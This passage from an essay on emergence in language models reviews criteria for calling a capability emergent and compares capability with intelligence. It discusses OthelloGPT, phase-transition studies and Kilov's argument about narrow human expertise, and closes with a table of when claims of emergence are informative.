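- Generalisation: what the system acquires on one task helps it with different ones.

A sudden jump in ability is not enough to show emergence. A program that lacks its final loop may fail every test and then pass them all once a programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call that improvement emergent.

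Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems such as water, in which simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models are of the second kind, because training adjusts each weight to fit an enormous amount of text. They say that one would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This is too strict if taken literally, because their own accepted examples include an error-correcting memory made of threshold units. In Hopfield's version of that memory, the designer chooses weights to store particular patterns, so training alone cannot disqualify a property.

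Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models suggestive but incomplete. OthelloGPT, for example, is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a short description of a long list of moves. But another study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose legal moves. They are more impressed by a study in which a model's loss dropped as the model acquired an internal structure for syntax.

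The J-space experiments of 2026 offer better evidence of causation, because swapping a few directions changed which concept the model named. They come close to meeting the minimum requirement for one kind of behaviour, but they did not test whether any ability appeared suddenly as models grew larger.

### Capability and intelligence

Even a capability that met these conditions would not amount to emergent intelligence, which Krakauer and colleagues define as solving many different problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. Physicists, for example, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric forces and sound, whereas a calculator has many efficient procedures but cannot adapt them to new purposes. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have at best shown capabilities, not emergent intelligence.

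Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a 1980 experiment, people read a story about a general who split his army into groups that converged on a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The story suggests the solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it when the story was presented as part of a memory task. Experts also transfer their skills poorly. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

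Kilov concludes that human expertise is mostly a large stock of specialised responses, and that a machine with millions of such specialisms could count as generally intelligent. He grants that discoveries like the inverse square law fit what Krakauer and colleagues describe. His evidence makes it hard to deny that machines are intelligent just because their skills are narrow. It is weaker evidence against requiring compression, because a chess expert who remembers a familiar group of pieces as one unit is using a compressed description, though one that works only for chess.

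### Recent work on sudden change

Researchers have not settled how much of the suddenness is real. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attributes it largely to non-linear metrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both the original claim and the metric argument without choosing between them. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a phase transition, but they come from too few models to support a firm conclusion.

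*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that small models abruptly acquired words of several characters during training. Following a model through training avoids one weakness of the 2022 comparisons, which used models with large gaps in scale between them. The result also suggests that abrupt change does not need a very large network.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) abandons the scale sense of emergence, arguing that a phenomenon that appears or disappears depending on how it is measured is not a reliable scientific concept. It reserves the word for global order that arises from local interactions, and requires a single local rule that the system applies repeatedly until it settles. Hopfield's memory comes close, except that its units are all connected to one another. An ordinary language model does not,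 because its signals pass once through a fixed series of layers with different weights. The requirement is clear enough to test, but it would exclude much that counts as emergent under other definitions.

### When a claim of emergence is informative

A claim of emergence is informative if it specifies the parts, their interactions, the resulting property of the whole, and an observation that would count against the claim. The table shows how four claims meet or fail these conditions.

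| Claim | Parts | Interactions | Macro-property | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is emergent | Neurons, perhaps | Not stated | Not defined | Not stated |
| Addition is emergent in the 2022 sense | Not stated | Not stated | Share of sums that are wholly right | A successful forecast from smaller models |
| The six-unit memory's error correction is emergent | Units | Weighted connections | Restoring the stored pattern | The memory still corrects errors after someone cuts the connections |
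| Closing brackets emerges from a small circuit | Neurons and attention heads | Weighted connections and averaging over tokens | Choosing one bracket or two | Long lists cause no extra errors |

Yudkowsky attacked claims like the first. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the second, but even if it were true, it would not explain how the model works. The other two describe how the parts produce the behaviour, so someone who doubts them can test them by cutting specific connections or trying specific lists.

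Yudkowsky could answer that the model of the parts provides the whole explanation in the last two claims, and that the word "emergent" adds nothing. He would be nearly right about the six-unit memory, since anyone who has the weights can calculate what it will do. The word is more useful before such a model exists. If a biologist has reason to think that a rhythm depends on how cells interact, calling it "emergent" in Wimsatt's sense implies that she should record from several cells at once and test their connections, as well as removing cells one at a time.
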